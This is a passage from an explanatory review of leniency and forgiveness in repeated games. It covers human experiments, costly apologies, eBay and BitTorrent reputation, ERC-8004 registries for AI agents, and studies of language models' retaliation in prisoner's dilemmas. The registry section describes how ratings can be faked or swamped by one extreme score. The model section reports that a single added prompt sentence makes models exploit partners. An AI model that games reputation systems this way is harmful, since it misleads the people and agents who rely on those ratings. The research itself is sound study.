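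Players were more lenient at the lower error rate, even though a defection is stronger evidence of bad intent when accidents are rare. The difference was only marginally significant, but the mix of players may explain it. An estimated 23 percent of players always defected at the higher error rate, compared with 5 percent at the lower one. If everyone else meant to cooperate every round, then under Bayes' rule the probability of facing a constant defector would still equal those percentages after a player saw one cooperation and one defection, because the computer reversed both moves equally often.

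### Which strategies players used, and what they earned

Different strategies often prescribe the same moves, so a player's moves don't identify a single strategy. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore listed 20 strategies and assumed that each player stuck to one, with occasional mistakes. They calculated which mixture of strategies made the recorded play most likely. The method recovered the true mixture well on simulated players, though it could miss strategies that fewer than 5 percent of players used.

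Lenient strategies accounted for 60 to 63 percent of players in the three main treatments that could support cooperation. The most common lenient strategy at a benefit of 4 was tit-for-two-tats, used by 20 percent of players. At a benefit of 2, it was a version of grim that waits for three consecutive rounds with a defection before punishing, used by 28 percent.

The researchers also simulated how many points each strategy would earn against the estimated mixture of players. These are the results at a benefit of 4, with one move in eight reversed.

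| Strategy | Lenient | Forgiving | Points per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-two-tats | yes | yes | 29.7 |
| Grim after three bad rounds | yes | no | 29.2 |
| Tit-for-tat | no | yes | 29.0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | no | only after mutual defection | 25.4 |
| Grim | no | no | 24.0 |
| Always-defect | no | no | 21.0 |

Strategies that were either lenient or forgiving did well, and being both added little. Tit-for-tat probably benefited from its partners here, since most of them were lenient and didn't retaliate in turn. When the benefit was 1.5, the ranking reversed, and always-defect earned 3.7 points a match while tit-for-two-tats earned 1.5.

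Altruism doesn't seem to explain the leniency. At the end of each session, players divided some money between themselves and a stranger, and those who gave more were no more lenient in the game.

The strategy estimates can't show whether people accept punishment for their own accidents, because the list of 20 strategies didn't include contrite tit-for-tat. Players could have used it, since they knew when the computer had reversed their own move. Matches of about eight rounds were also too short to separate players who never forgive from those who punish for three rounds or more.

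### How the results compare with theory

The theory correctly predicted when leniency would appear. In the donation game, the greatest safe generosity is 1 − *c*/*b* if the game goes on indefinitely and errors are rare. In this experiment the match might end before a partner could retaliate, and errors weakened the link between a defection and its punishment. Allowing for both, the limit is

1 − *c*/(*b* × 7/8 × 3/4).

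This gives no safe generosity at a benefit of 1.5, 24 percent at 2, 39 percent at 2.5 and 62 percent at 4. Actual leniency jumped between 1.5 and 2, as predicted, but stayed at about two thirds as the benefit rose further. Players seem to have noticed whether cooperation could last, but not to have adjusted their leniency to how much generosity was safe.

The limit applies to an agent that forgives every defection at the same rate, whereas most lenient players excused only the first one or two. Exceeding it wasn't necessarily a mistake, but it did let players be exploited by strategies that defected in the first round and then played a lenient rule. Hardly anyone used these exploitative strategies. The best cooperative strategy in use earned 5.3 percent less than the best exploitative one at a benefit of 2, and 0.2 percent less at a benefit of 4.

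Evolutionary simulations predicted people's play less well. They favored win-stay, lose-shift, which is an equilibrium at a benefit of 4, but Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign that anyone played it. They suspect that people find it counterintuitive to cooperate after mutual defection. Most players also didn't forgive at random, as generous tit-for-tat does. When the researchers added random strategies to the analysis, most of the leniency still came from strategies that depend on more than the previous round.

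The stakes in these experiments were low. At 30 points to the dollar, cooperating once more with a defector cost about 7 cents. The players also knew the exact error rate, which B in the opening example would have to estimate.

### When players see different things

Both players in that experiment saw the same moves. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) tested whether players are still lenient when they don't see the same moves. The 206 participants, at New York University, played matches that continued after each round with probability 0.9, and the benefit of cooperating was 3.8 times its cost.

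One group saw the partner's true moves. The other two saw signals that misreported a move 10 percent of the time, which is a perception error. In the public-signal group, both players saw both signals, so a player could tell when the partner had received a false signal of defection and might retaliate. In the private-signal group, each player saw only the signal about the partner's move, which is the situation where contrition fails.

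The table shows how often players cooperated after each outcome of the previous round, with their own move first and the partner's reported move second.

| Last round | True moves | Public signals | Private signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 95% | 92% | 92% |
| CD | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| DC | 22% | 47% | 35% |
| DD | 11% | 14% | 11% |

The CD row includes partners with a bad record. When a player had cooperated throughout and received only good reports until the latest one, leniency was significantly higher with either kind of noisy signal than with true moves, and didn't differ significantly between public and private signals. Players cooperated in 46 percent of all rounds with private signals, the same as with true moves, and in 58 percent with public signals. The DD row again gives no support to win-stay, lose-shift.

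The evidence on forgiveness is less consistent. The estimated strategies were most forgiving when signals were public. But among players in their first spell of punishment, a single good report was most likely to restore cooperation when it showed the partner's true move.

When signals were private, an estimated 20 percent of players kept a running score between −2 and 2. They added a point for each cooperative report, subtracted one for each defection, and cooperated while the score was zero or higher. In the study's 2019 published version, Aoyagi and colleagues conclude that such changes in strategy reduce the damage from noise. Graded reputations similarly protect an agent from a single misreading.

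Leniency matters less when players can see what a partner meant to do. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, kept the execution errors but revealed each player's intended move. Cooperation rose to about the level of games without errors. Rand and colleagues report that most players responded only to intentions and used simpler strategies with shorter memories.

Software agents can rarely read each other's intentions, but they can announce them. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017), players could send a message about their intended move, which their partner could not verify. Most messages were honest, although most players lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when the returns to cooperating were high and reduced it when those returns were low.

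### How much history players see

Lenient rules need some memory, since a player has to know whether a defection is the first. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) controlled that memory directly in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*. They put 368 students into groups of eight and paired them anonymously at random for 150 rounds. Before each move, the screen showed the last zero, one, two, three or four rounds between that pair.

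Cooperation fell to about 10 percent when players saw no history, but eventually passed 50 percent when they saw any. It was highest, at about 60 percent, when they saw two rounds. This was significantly higher than with zero or four rounds, but the study doesn't establish that two rounds are better than one or three.

Players who saw a longer unbroken record of cooperation were less likely to defect. Those who saw only mutual defection were more likely to try cooperating again if they saw one round of it than if they saw two or more. Ma and colleagues conclude that longer memory makes cooperation harder to restore. But four rounds of defection are also stronger evidence against a partner than one, so players may have been responding to the evidence rather than holding a longer grudge.

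The computer never reversed moves in this experiment, so it doesn't show how much memory helps when defections may be accidents. People seem to use more memory in that case. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that 65 percent of players used strategies that depend on more than the previous round in games with errors, compared with 28 percent in games without them.

### Apologies and compensation

An offender can also try to end a quarrel by apologizing. Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, argue that a costly apology is convincing because only someone who values the relationship would pay for it. Let *g* be the gain from exploiting a partner once, *m* the gain from each round of cooperation, and *w* the chance of another round. An apology that costs *a* separates honest offenders from exploiters when

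*g* < *a* < *m* × *w*/(1 − *w*).

If exploitation earns 5 points, cooperation earns 3 a round and *w* is 0.9, the price must be between 5 and 27 points. As in the simulations of paid apologies, the price has to exceed what an insincere player would gain.

Two experiments tested whether victims find an apology more sincere when the apologizer gives something up to make it. In the first, 60 Japanese students imagined that a friend had returned a borrowed dictionary late. They rated the apology as more sincere if the friend also bought them lunch. The free lunch might have raised the ratings by putting them in a better mood, so the second experiment, with 77 students, used sacrifices that didn't benefit the victim, such as canceling a work shift to apologize sooner. These also made the apology seem more sincere.

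The third experiment measured behavior. Forty-two students were told that a partner, who was in fact fictitious, had kept 800 of 1,000 yen and was sorry. Everyone received the same handwritten sentence, but half the notes indicated that the sender had paid the experimenter 500 yen to write it. Seven of 21 students sent a complaint after the free apology, compared with 1 of 21 after the costly one. That student wrote that the partner wouldn't really pay.

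Going to some trouble to apologize helped only if the offender chose to do it. In a follow-up, a friend who waited an hour to apologize scored 4.67 out of 5 for sincerity. A friend who apologized without going to any trouble scored 3.83, and one who had been stuck at a station for an hour because of a train accident scored 3.41. It also mattered who received the apology. In another follow-up, with 20 students, the supposed partner had treated two people unfairly but paid to apologize to only one of them. Students rated the apology at 4.56 if they were that person and 3.45 if they weren't.

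A victim can believe an apology and still not forgive. In *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*, Ohtsubo and Higuchi failed to replicate an earlier result in which a costly apology for accidental harm seemed more sincere but didn't make victims more forgiving. It therefore remains unclear how much a costly apology helps after an accident.

The evidence that compensation helps is more consistent. Ohtsubo and Watanabe cite several studies in which people forgave more readily when the offender offered a gift or made up for the loss. But these studies don't show whether victims responded to the offender's sacrifice or to what they received.

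Few experiments have tested apologies in repeated games, where forgiving means risking another defection. Ohtsubo and Watanabe review three, which had conflicting results. One found that free apologies did little to restore trust. Another found that they helped slightly and that costly ones helped more. The third found that free apologies helped and that cost had no significant effect. Ohtsubo and Watanabe suggest that the structure of each game may explain the different results, since a player who expects to gain from future rounds has a reason to forgive even if the apology is insincere.

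## Records from online markets and networks

The players in these experiments risked a few dollars on partners they knew for a few minutes. Online markets have years of records of people risking real money on strangers. But buyers don't give bad ratings at random, so a seller who received one may already have been different from other sellers.

### A seller's first negative rating

eBay buyers can rate a seller after a purchase, and later buyers see the ratings. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed a panel of sellers through their feedback histories and compared sales growth before and after the first negative rating. Weekly growth fell from plus 5 percent to minus 8 percent. If each rate lasted four weeks, a seller who started with 100 sales a week would end up with 72 instead of 122. A 2006 draft of the study put the fall at plus 7 to minus 7 percent,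 so the exact figures are less certain than the direction.

On eBay, a seller's later negative ratings arrived 25 percent faster than the first and did much less damage. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received negative ratings more often than their lifetime average.

The weaker effect of later negative ratings is odd if buyers reason like the two-type Bayesian agent described earlier. After five good days and one failure, that agent puts the chance of an opportunist at only 4 percent, but a second failure raises it to 31 percent. A second bad rating should therefore hurt a seller with a long clean record more than the first. The eBay pattern makes more sense if buyers thought some sellers never fail, because the first negative rating would show that a seller isn't one of them and a second would add little information.

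### Did the rating cause the decline?

The obvious explanation is that buyers saw the rating and bought from other sellers. In a 2004 version of the paper, Cabral and Hortaçsu model a further effect, in which a seller with a worse reputation makes less effort, which brings in more complaints and damages its reputation further. That would explain why later negative ratings arrive faster.

The rating could also be a symptom of neglect by a seller who has lost interest or plans to quit. Such a seller may ship late and let the business run down. In that case, sales would have fallen even if the first unhappy buyer had left no rating. The cluster of negative ratings before exit fits this explanation well.

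Comparing each seller with their own past removes permanent differences between sellers, but it can't separate the effect of a rating from a change in the seller at about the same time. If nothing had changed, the second negative rating should have taken about as long to arrive as the first. Something probably did change, but it may have been the buyers, who could be more willing to complain about a seller who already has a negative rating.

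If the rating caused the decline, more forgiving buyers could have kept a decent seller in business, but if it was a symptom, the buyers who left were right to do so.

### Retaliatory ratings

For years, eBay let buyers and sellers post negative ratings of each other. A seller could wait for the buyer's rating and respond to a negative one with a negative rating of the buyer, so an unhappy buyer had a reason not to post a rating.

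Fear of retaliation makes a clean record much weaker evidence of honesty. Suppose only one unhappy buyer in five dares to leave a negative rating. An honest seller who fails on 5 percent of sales then gets a negative rating on 1 percent of them, and an opportunist who fails on 50 percent gets one on 10 percent. A negative rating still multiplies the odds of opportunism by ten, but a sale without one multiplies them by 0.91, compared with 0.53 if every unhappy buyer complained. It therefore takes about 24 sales without a negative rating to offset one negative rating, instead of 3.6.

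eBay also let two traders agree to withdraw their ratings of each other. That is a sensible way to clear a record after a refund, but it turned retaliation into a bargaining chip. A seller who shipped a broken lamp could post a complaint about the buyer and offer to remove it if the buyer did the same. The seller's record would look the same as if they had paid for the lamp. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels devoted a 2018 paper to the strategic gaming of such withdrawal options. eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings in 2008.

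In an earlier study, *Engineering Trust* (2013), the same researchers examined feedback patterns on eBay and other platforms, then ran laboratory markets in which they changed how feedback flowed. They found that reciprocity distorts both the amount and the content of traders' feedback. Redesigning the flow produced more accurate reputations, more trust and more efficient trade. One such design hides both ratings until both traders have submitted theirs, so neither can respond to the other's. Because the researchers controlled the rules, the experiments are better evidence of cause than eBay's records.

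### When an offender can change its name

A seller with a bad record can also leave and return under a new name, as Cabral and Hortaçsu noted in 2004. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, showed that if new names are free and everyone treats newcomers well, a bad record has no consequences. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues", which means accepting poor treatment from established players until they have a reputation of their own.

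Suppose the usual payoffs apply and a newcomer's dues are one round of cooperating while its partner defects. A cheat that returns under a new name then loses 3 points, as it would under tit-for-tat's retaliation, so one round of dues is enough to deter cheating if the chance of another round is above two in three. Unlike this retaliation, though, dues also fall on every honest newcomer.

Friedman and Resnick proved that this waste is hard to avoid. They modeled a large population of players who meet at random, live for a limited time, can change names and occasionally make mistakes. No equilibrium in that game sustains significantly more cooperation than paying dues. If players never made mistakes, a community could trust all newcomers and threaten to distrust every one of them after a single defection, but in this game the first accidental defection would trigger the threat.

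When agents can easily replace their names, a community is also limited in what it can require of an offender that wants to make amends. If a known offender must accept three rounds of punishment and a stranger only one, the offender saves 6 points by becoming a stranger. It will keep its old name and repair its reputation only if that name is worth enough to offset those 6 points. Under the beta score, an agent with ten good acts and one failure still scores well above a newcomer's 0.5 and should keep its name, while an agent with two failures and nothing else scores 0.25 and should drop it. Agents that failed early are therefore the most likely to abandon their names, so a market's records will contain few examples of them recovering.

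*Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of University of Luxembourg seminar slides on the paper, lists charging for names and committing each participant to a single name as alternatives to dues. A fee lets others trust newcomers at once, but it keeps out honest participants who can't afford it.

### BitTorrent's optimistic unchoking

The file-sharing system BitTorrent has to deal with both newcomers and free riders, and it doesn't distinguish between them. People downloading the same file send each other the pieces they already have. Cohen (2003), in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*, describes the method as tit-for-tat. Each client uploads to the peers that have recently sent it data fastest and "chokes" the others by sending them nothing.

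Strict tit-for-tat would lock out newcomers, which have no pieces to trade. Each client therefore reserves one upload slot for a peer that hasn't earned it, a practice called optimistic unchoking. In the version Bhayani describes in *BitTorrent's Choke Algorithm*, the three fastest peers get regular slots, and a fourth, optimistic slot moves to a different peer every 30 seconds. A peer that sends data back quickly enough can win a regular slot; otherwise it is choked again. According to the University of Washington's *Bittyrant* course notes, the free slot also lets a client look for better sources. The client has a selfish reason to give second chances, because a peer it has been ignoring may be faster than its current partners.

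A BitTorrent client gives away one upload slot in four, however many free riders there are, whereas a generous tit-for-tat agent that forgives every defection with probability 1/3 loses ten times as much to ten defectors as to one. Free riders can still download, but slowly. If 40 clients each rotate the free slot among 40 choked peers, a free rider on all 40 lists will hold one slot at a time on average, compared with three or more for a typical contributor.

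Piatek, Isdal and colleagues, in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, showed that strategic clients can nevertheless exploit the system. Selfish peers can take advantage of the regular slots as well as the generous part of the rule. A client divides its upload capacity equally among the peers it serves, so a peer that sends barely enough to qualify gets as much back as one that sends far more.

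### Registries for AI agents

Software agents now have their own public reputation records. The best-studied ones follow ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering and rating AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. These blockchains are shared ledgers whose past entries nobody can delete. The standard's contracts went live in January 2026, though *AgentValve* (2026), an October paper on payments between agents, still calls it a proposal.

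The rules changed considerably on the way. In the first draft, by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), an agent that accepted a task authorized its client to rate it. The table compares a later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, with the contracts in use, as Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*

| | Later draft | Contracts in use |
|---|---|---|
| Who can rate an agent | Clients the agent has authorized | Anyone except its owner and operators |
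| Permitted ratings | 0 to 100 | Almost any number, positive or negative |
| Can the rater withdraw a rating? | Yes | Yes, but the record stays visible |
| Who can reply to a rating | Anyone | Anyone |
| Do ratings expire? | No, only the authorization does | No |
| Can an owner get a new identity? | Yes, by registering again | Yes, by registering again |

Under the draft, an agent could refuse to authorize a rating it expected to be bad. The contracts in use don't allow this, but they also accept ratings from people who have never dealt with the agent.

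The reply function is the closest thing to a formal apology. The draft's example is an agent showing that it has paid a refund. Xiong and colleagues found that owners had replied to ratings for 8.5 percent of agents on the Base blockchain and for almost none on Ethereum or BNB Smart Chain. A reply doesn't change the agent's score, and only the original rater can remove a rating from the average. But Quicknode (2026), a company that runs a website for browsing the registry, lowers an agent's reliability score when clients frequently retract ratings, so an agent that persuades clients to withdraw complaints by compensating them could lose points.

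Repair through good behavior is slow because the contract's built-in summary is a plain average. After one rating of 0, an agent needs 99 ratings of 100 each to bring its average back to 99. On Base, the median fee for posting a rating is $0.0027, so an owner could post 99 fake ratings from other addresses for about 27 cents.

A false accusation can do even more harm. Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single rating of about −155,000 would cut the average of the most-rated agent, which has 1,552 ratings, from 99.9 to 0. Raising it to 90 would then take almost 14,000 perfect ratings. Users can protect themselves by choosing whose ratings to count, as the specification warns them to, but the services meant to vet raters don't exist yet. *AgentValve* warns that a buying agent that bases payment decisions directly on such a score may risk an unlimited amount.

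Changing identity is easy too. An owner can register a new agent for a transaction fee or acquire an existing one, since each identity is a transferable token that keeps its ratings. In *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, Liu (2026) found that 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents were transferred within about two weeks. Most of these transfers may not have been sales, because some platforms register identities in bulk and pass them on to users. Xiong and colleagues traced 6,909 such transfers on Base to a single platform.

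*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes linking an agent's identities across blockchains and keeping penalties on the central account even if the agent unlinks the identity that earned them. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* presents a draft standard that ties agents to internet domain names. This lets a partner check who it is dealing with but doesn't stop an offender from buying another domain. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) describes Cairn, a platform where agents look up a service before using it and submit ratings with evidence afterwards. Cairn uses a beta score that gives older ratings less weight, so a reformed agent can recover from earlier bad ratings. Chard tested it in simulation against lying and colluding raters and also reports a case study of rating agents in production.

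### How agents use the registries

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
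| Raters flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once those raters are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The researchers flagged raters whose accounts got their first funds from the same source. A shared source suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, since unrelated people can fund their accounts from the same exchange. Other evidence also suggests coordination. One operator on Base funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those accounts then did nothing further. Only 6.2 percent of all raters on Base had ever made the kind of payment that agents there normally use.

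The registries have grown since then, but ratings are still sparse. ASPERN, a site that tracks them across more blockchains, counted about 2.36 million registrations and 912,000 ratings around the end of November 2026. Ten addresses had written 34 percent of the ratings. Only a tenth of registered agents had any rating, and 92 percent of those had a single rater, so another agent has no way to tell whether a bad rating reflects one client's grudge or a pattern of bad behavior.

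*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that ordinary accounts give most of the feedback in the ERC-8004 registries and that agents rarely rate each other. The registries therefore can't yet show whether agents go back to partners that have failed them.

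## Language models: responses to a defection in repeated games

Researchers can test more directly whether an agent returns to a partner that has failed it. They put a language model in a repeated game and control its partner's moves.

### GPT-4 after a single defection

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test using OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. GPT-4 played ten rounds against a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 10 and the other got 0. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected in every remaining round. It almost always did the same when the researchers renamed or reordered the options, changed the cover story or made the game longer.

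GPT-4's continued defection looks like a grudge, but it was also the more profitable choice. The program never retaliated, so GPT-4 earned 90 points, compared with the 72 it would have earned by forgiving at once. The prompt also gave the length of the game as ten rounds, which makes constant defection the equilibrium. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 beforehand that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round.

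When the prompt added that other players sometimes make mistakes, an idea borrowed from experiments with people, GPT-4 went back to cooperating after the defection, although defecting would still have earned it more. Its response depended on whether the prompt offered an innocent explanation, much as people's did in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment.

### Five models' memory-one strategies

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked each model what it would do after every possible outcome, whereas a ten-round game tests an agent only in the situations that happen to arise. The prompt described several rounds of interaction with "another agent", called the two actions L and R, and gave the usual payoffs and the result of the last round. It didn't mention cooperation, the prisoner's dilemma or mistakes. The researchers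 tested each model 50 times in each of the five situations. The table shows how often the models cooperated, with the model's own last move listed first.

| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% | Win-stay, lose-shift |
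| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 54% | 100% | Between win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% | Generous tit-for-tat |

Llama cooperated 26 percent of the time after a partner had defected against it. The other four models always defected in response, but they had no reason to suspect that the partner's defection was an accident. Llama's rate is below the limit of one third derived earlier for these payoffs, so a partner gains nothing by defecting against it.

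In an endless game, a constant defector does no better than a cooperator against any of the five strategies. If each round has a 1 percent chance of being the last, this holds only against GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies. A constant defector then does slightly better than a cooperator against Claude's, as it does against win-stay, lose-shift.

Pal and colleagues also described a single-round game, where cooperation can't earn anything later. Llama cooperated in all 50 trials, Gemini in 8 and the other three models in none. Llama's cooperation in the repeated game may therefore depend little on what it could gain in later rounds.

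The researchers chose settings meant to make each model answer almost the same way every time, so the percentages, including GPT-5's 54 percent, may not match how often the models would cooperate under other settings.

### One accident between two copies of a model

Pal and colleagues also had the models play each other, in all 15 pairings. When the models were told that the game would last at least ten rounds, they all cooperated in every round. When they were told that it would last exactly ten, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round. Cooperation rates alone would make the five models look almost identical.

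Nothing went wrong in those games, but the elicited rates can be used to calculate what would happen if something did. Suppose A and B are copies of the same model and A's job crashes on day two. On day three, A follows its DC rate and B follows its CD rate. If both are GPT-5, B always retaliates, while A cooperates with probability 0.54. If A cooperates, the roles swap and the same odds apply the next day. If A defects, both have defected, and both cooperate the next day. Mutual cooperation therefore returns after an average of 1/0.46 + 1 ≈ 3.2 days.

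The table shows the same calculation for all five models, assuming independent choices and no further accidents. Pal and colleagues also asked the models to choose moves after seeing two rounds instead of one, and the last column shows the calculation with those answers.

| Model | What follows the crash, one round visible | Points lost by the pair | Average days until both cooperate | The same, two rounds visible |
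|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Alternating defections | 1 a day, without end | Never | Never |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mutual defection, with failed attempts to cooperate | 26.5 | 9.5 | Never |
| GPT-4o | Mutual defection | 4 a day, without end | Never | Never |
| GPT-5 | Alternating defections, then a day of mutual defection | 6.2 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mostly alternating defections | 4.1 | 3.9 | 1.2 |

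Claude always cooperates after its own defection and after mutual defection, yet two copies of it never return to mutual cooperation. Forgiver has the same weakness whenever agents move at the same time. GPT-5 recovers because it is less likely to cooperate after its own defection. When the offender defects again, both agents end up in mutual defection, after which both cooperate.

Fifty answers are also too few to show that a model never cooperates. If a model cooperates in none of 50 trials, its true cooperation rate could still be as high as 7 percent. At that rate, two copies of Claude would make peace after about 14 days.

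With two rounds visible, Llama shows something close to contrition. B keeps cooperating after the crash 76 percent of the time. If B retaliates, A sees that it defected first and accepts the punishment, and both cooperate on day four. GPT-5 also usually accepts retaliation, but the agent that retaliated resumes cooperating only half the time. Two copies of Gemini would eventually recover with one round visible, but they defect forever with two. Two copies of Claude enter a four-day cycle in which both defect every second day, and each averages 1.75 points.

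Llama's quick recovery makes it exploitable. A partner that defects every second day against the two-round version averages about 3.7 points and leaves Llama with 1.7. Tit-for-two-tats has the same weakness, and a designer who chose Llama for its forgiveness would have to watch for partners that discover it.

### The effect of one added sentence

Adding one sentence to the prompt can change these rules, as Pal and colleagues found when they repeated the one-round questions. All five models almost always defected when told to "exploit the other agent as much as possible". A much milder instruction, "Maximize your own number of points", had nearly the same effect on Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, even though the original prompt already said that the final reward was the model's total points. An operator might write such an instruction without expecting it to cause conflict.

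Four other sentences encouraged consideration for the partner. With each of them, every model cooperated in the first round and after mutual defection, and nearly always cooperated after a round in which it alone had defected. The models differed in how they treated a partner that had just defected against them, as the table shows.

| Added sentence | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
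| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| "Think about fair outcomes" | 0% | 96% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare" | 0% | 80% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | 100% | 4% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| "Be a saint" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A request for fairness can slow recovery. When asked to be fair, GPT-5 always cooperates after its own defection but retaliates 98 percent of the time when its partner defects. By the same calculation as before, two copies would take turns defecting for about 50 days after one crash, instead of recovering in 3.2 days. The exact figure rests on one cooperative answer in 50, but recovery is clearly slower, because the request removes the mutual defection through which GPT-5 used to recover. Two copies of Gemini given the same request would return to mutual cooperation almost at once. "Be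 a saint" makes four of the models forgive by making them cooperate unconditionally, which leaves them defenseless against exploitation.

Information about the length of the game also affected the models differently. When Pal and colleagues told them that each round had a 1 percent chance of being the last, Llama switched from generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger. Claude kept playing Forgiver even when the chance was 50 percent, which is too high for tit-for-tat to deter cheating at these payoffs. Gemini and GPT-5 came closest to what the theory predicts, cooperating less as the end became more likely. GPT-4o became more willing to cooperate after mutual defection, but two of the paper's tables give different figures for how often it did so.

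The researchers also varied the cost of cooperating from 0 to 10 points while keeping its benefit to the partner at 10. GPT-5 responded sensibly, with its return rate after mutual defection falling from 98 percent at a cost of 1 to 48 percent at a cost of 9. Llama's leniency didn't follow the incentives. An agent that forgives at a fixed rate can safely excuse up to 80 percent of defections at a cost of 2, but only 10 percent at a cost of 9. Llama excused 26 percent at a cost of 2 and 34 percent at a cost of 9.

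### Longer histories and less cooperation

In the two-round calculation, extra history helped Llama and hurt Gemini and GPT-5. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, took the question much further, with logs of up to 80 rounds and matches of up to 500. They tested seven open-weight models, each playing against copies of itself in four games:

- the prisoner's dilemma;
- a public goods game for three players;
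- a trust game, in which the two players choose at the same time and their payoffs are unequal;
- the traveler's dilemma, in which each player names a number from 2 to 5, both receive the lower one, and 2 points pass from the player who named the higher number to the other.

The prompt gave the probability of another round as 99 percent and set the goal as the highest long-run total. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move. Nobody reversed any moves, so the models chose every defection.

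In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, agents cooperated less when they saw 80 past rounds than when they saw two. The drop was sometimes small, as with Mistral-7B in the trust game, where cooperation fell from 37.8 to 34.8 percent. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed above 90 percent.

| Model and game | 2 rounds visible | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 36.2% | 16.7% | 20.6% |
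| Mistral-7B, prisoner's dilemma | 96.9% | 93.6% | 94.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 75.4% | 50.4% | 13.1% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trust game | 50.8% | 47.0% | 45.7% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trust game | 98.0% | 92.0% | 99.2% | 98.3% |

GPT-OSS-20B had the largest drop in cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, mostly while the history it saw was still short. It cooperated in 84.9 percent of rounds when it saw three past rounds, but in only 36.2 percent when it saw five. A designer therefore can't avoid the problem just by preventing very long logs.

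The two models in the table were the only ones whose cooperation declined in the prisoner's dilemma. The other five cooperated in practically every round. Liu and colleagues call such combinations "memory immune", but even the longest logs of these five models contained almost no defections, so the results don't show that the models would forgive one.

To see which agent was responsible for the decline, the researchers paired two copies of the same model in the trust game, one that saw a log of two rounds and one that saw a log of 80. In all five models tested, the copy with the longer log cooperated less. With Llama 4 Scout, that copy cooperated in 4 percent of rounds and its partner in 32 percent.

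A further experiment separated the effect of the log's length from that of its content. Agents in the trust game still saw 80 rounds, but the researchers replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The table compares this setup with showing agents two or 80 real rounds.

| Model | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 78 invented rounds and 2 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.8% | 6.9% | 97.4% |
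| Llama 4 Scout | 45.0% | 2.2% | 87.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51.2% | 9.5% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% | 36.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 34.8% | 45.4% |

The logs behind the third column of figures are as long as those behind the second, so length alone can't explain the decline. But the invented record also worked better than hiding the old rounds. A Bayesian agent would behave the same way, so we can't use this experiment, or Ma and colleagues' study of people, to distinguish a grudge from a reasonable inference.

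Most of the improvement disappeared within forty real rounds, as Llama 4 Scout's cooperation fell back to 12 percent and Gemma's to 11 percent.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning makes the decline worse, by having the models give only their move. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, lower in four and the same in seven. The largest difference was for Llama 3.3 in the trust game, where cooperation was 100 percent without reasoning and 6.9 percent with it. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation still fell without reasoning, from 96.8 percent with two visible rounds to 25.3 percent with 80. In the public goods game, Gemma contributed 53 percent of the time with reasoning and never without it.

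As logs grew longer, the models' written reasoning used words such as "risk" and "betray" about as often as before, but the use of words such as "trust" and "mutual" fell, by 57 percent for GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers conclude that the models attend less to the benefits of future cooperation rather than becoming more suspicious, an idea they later tested by fine-tuning. The word counts alone are weak evidence for this, since agents stuck in mutual defection have less cooperation to write about.

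### Strategies written in advance and tested with noise

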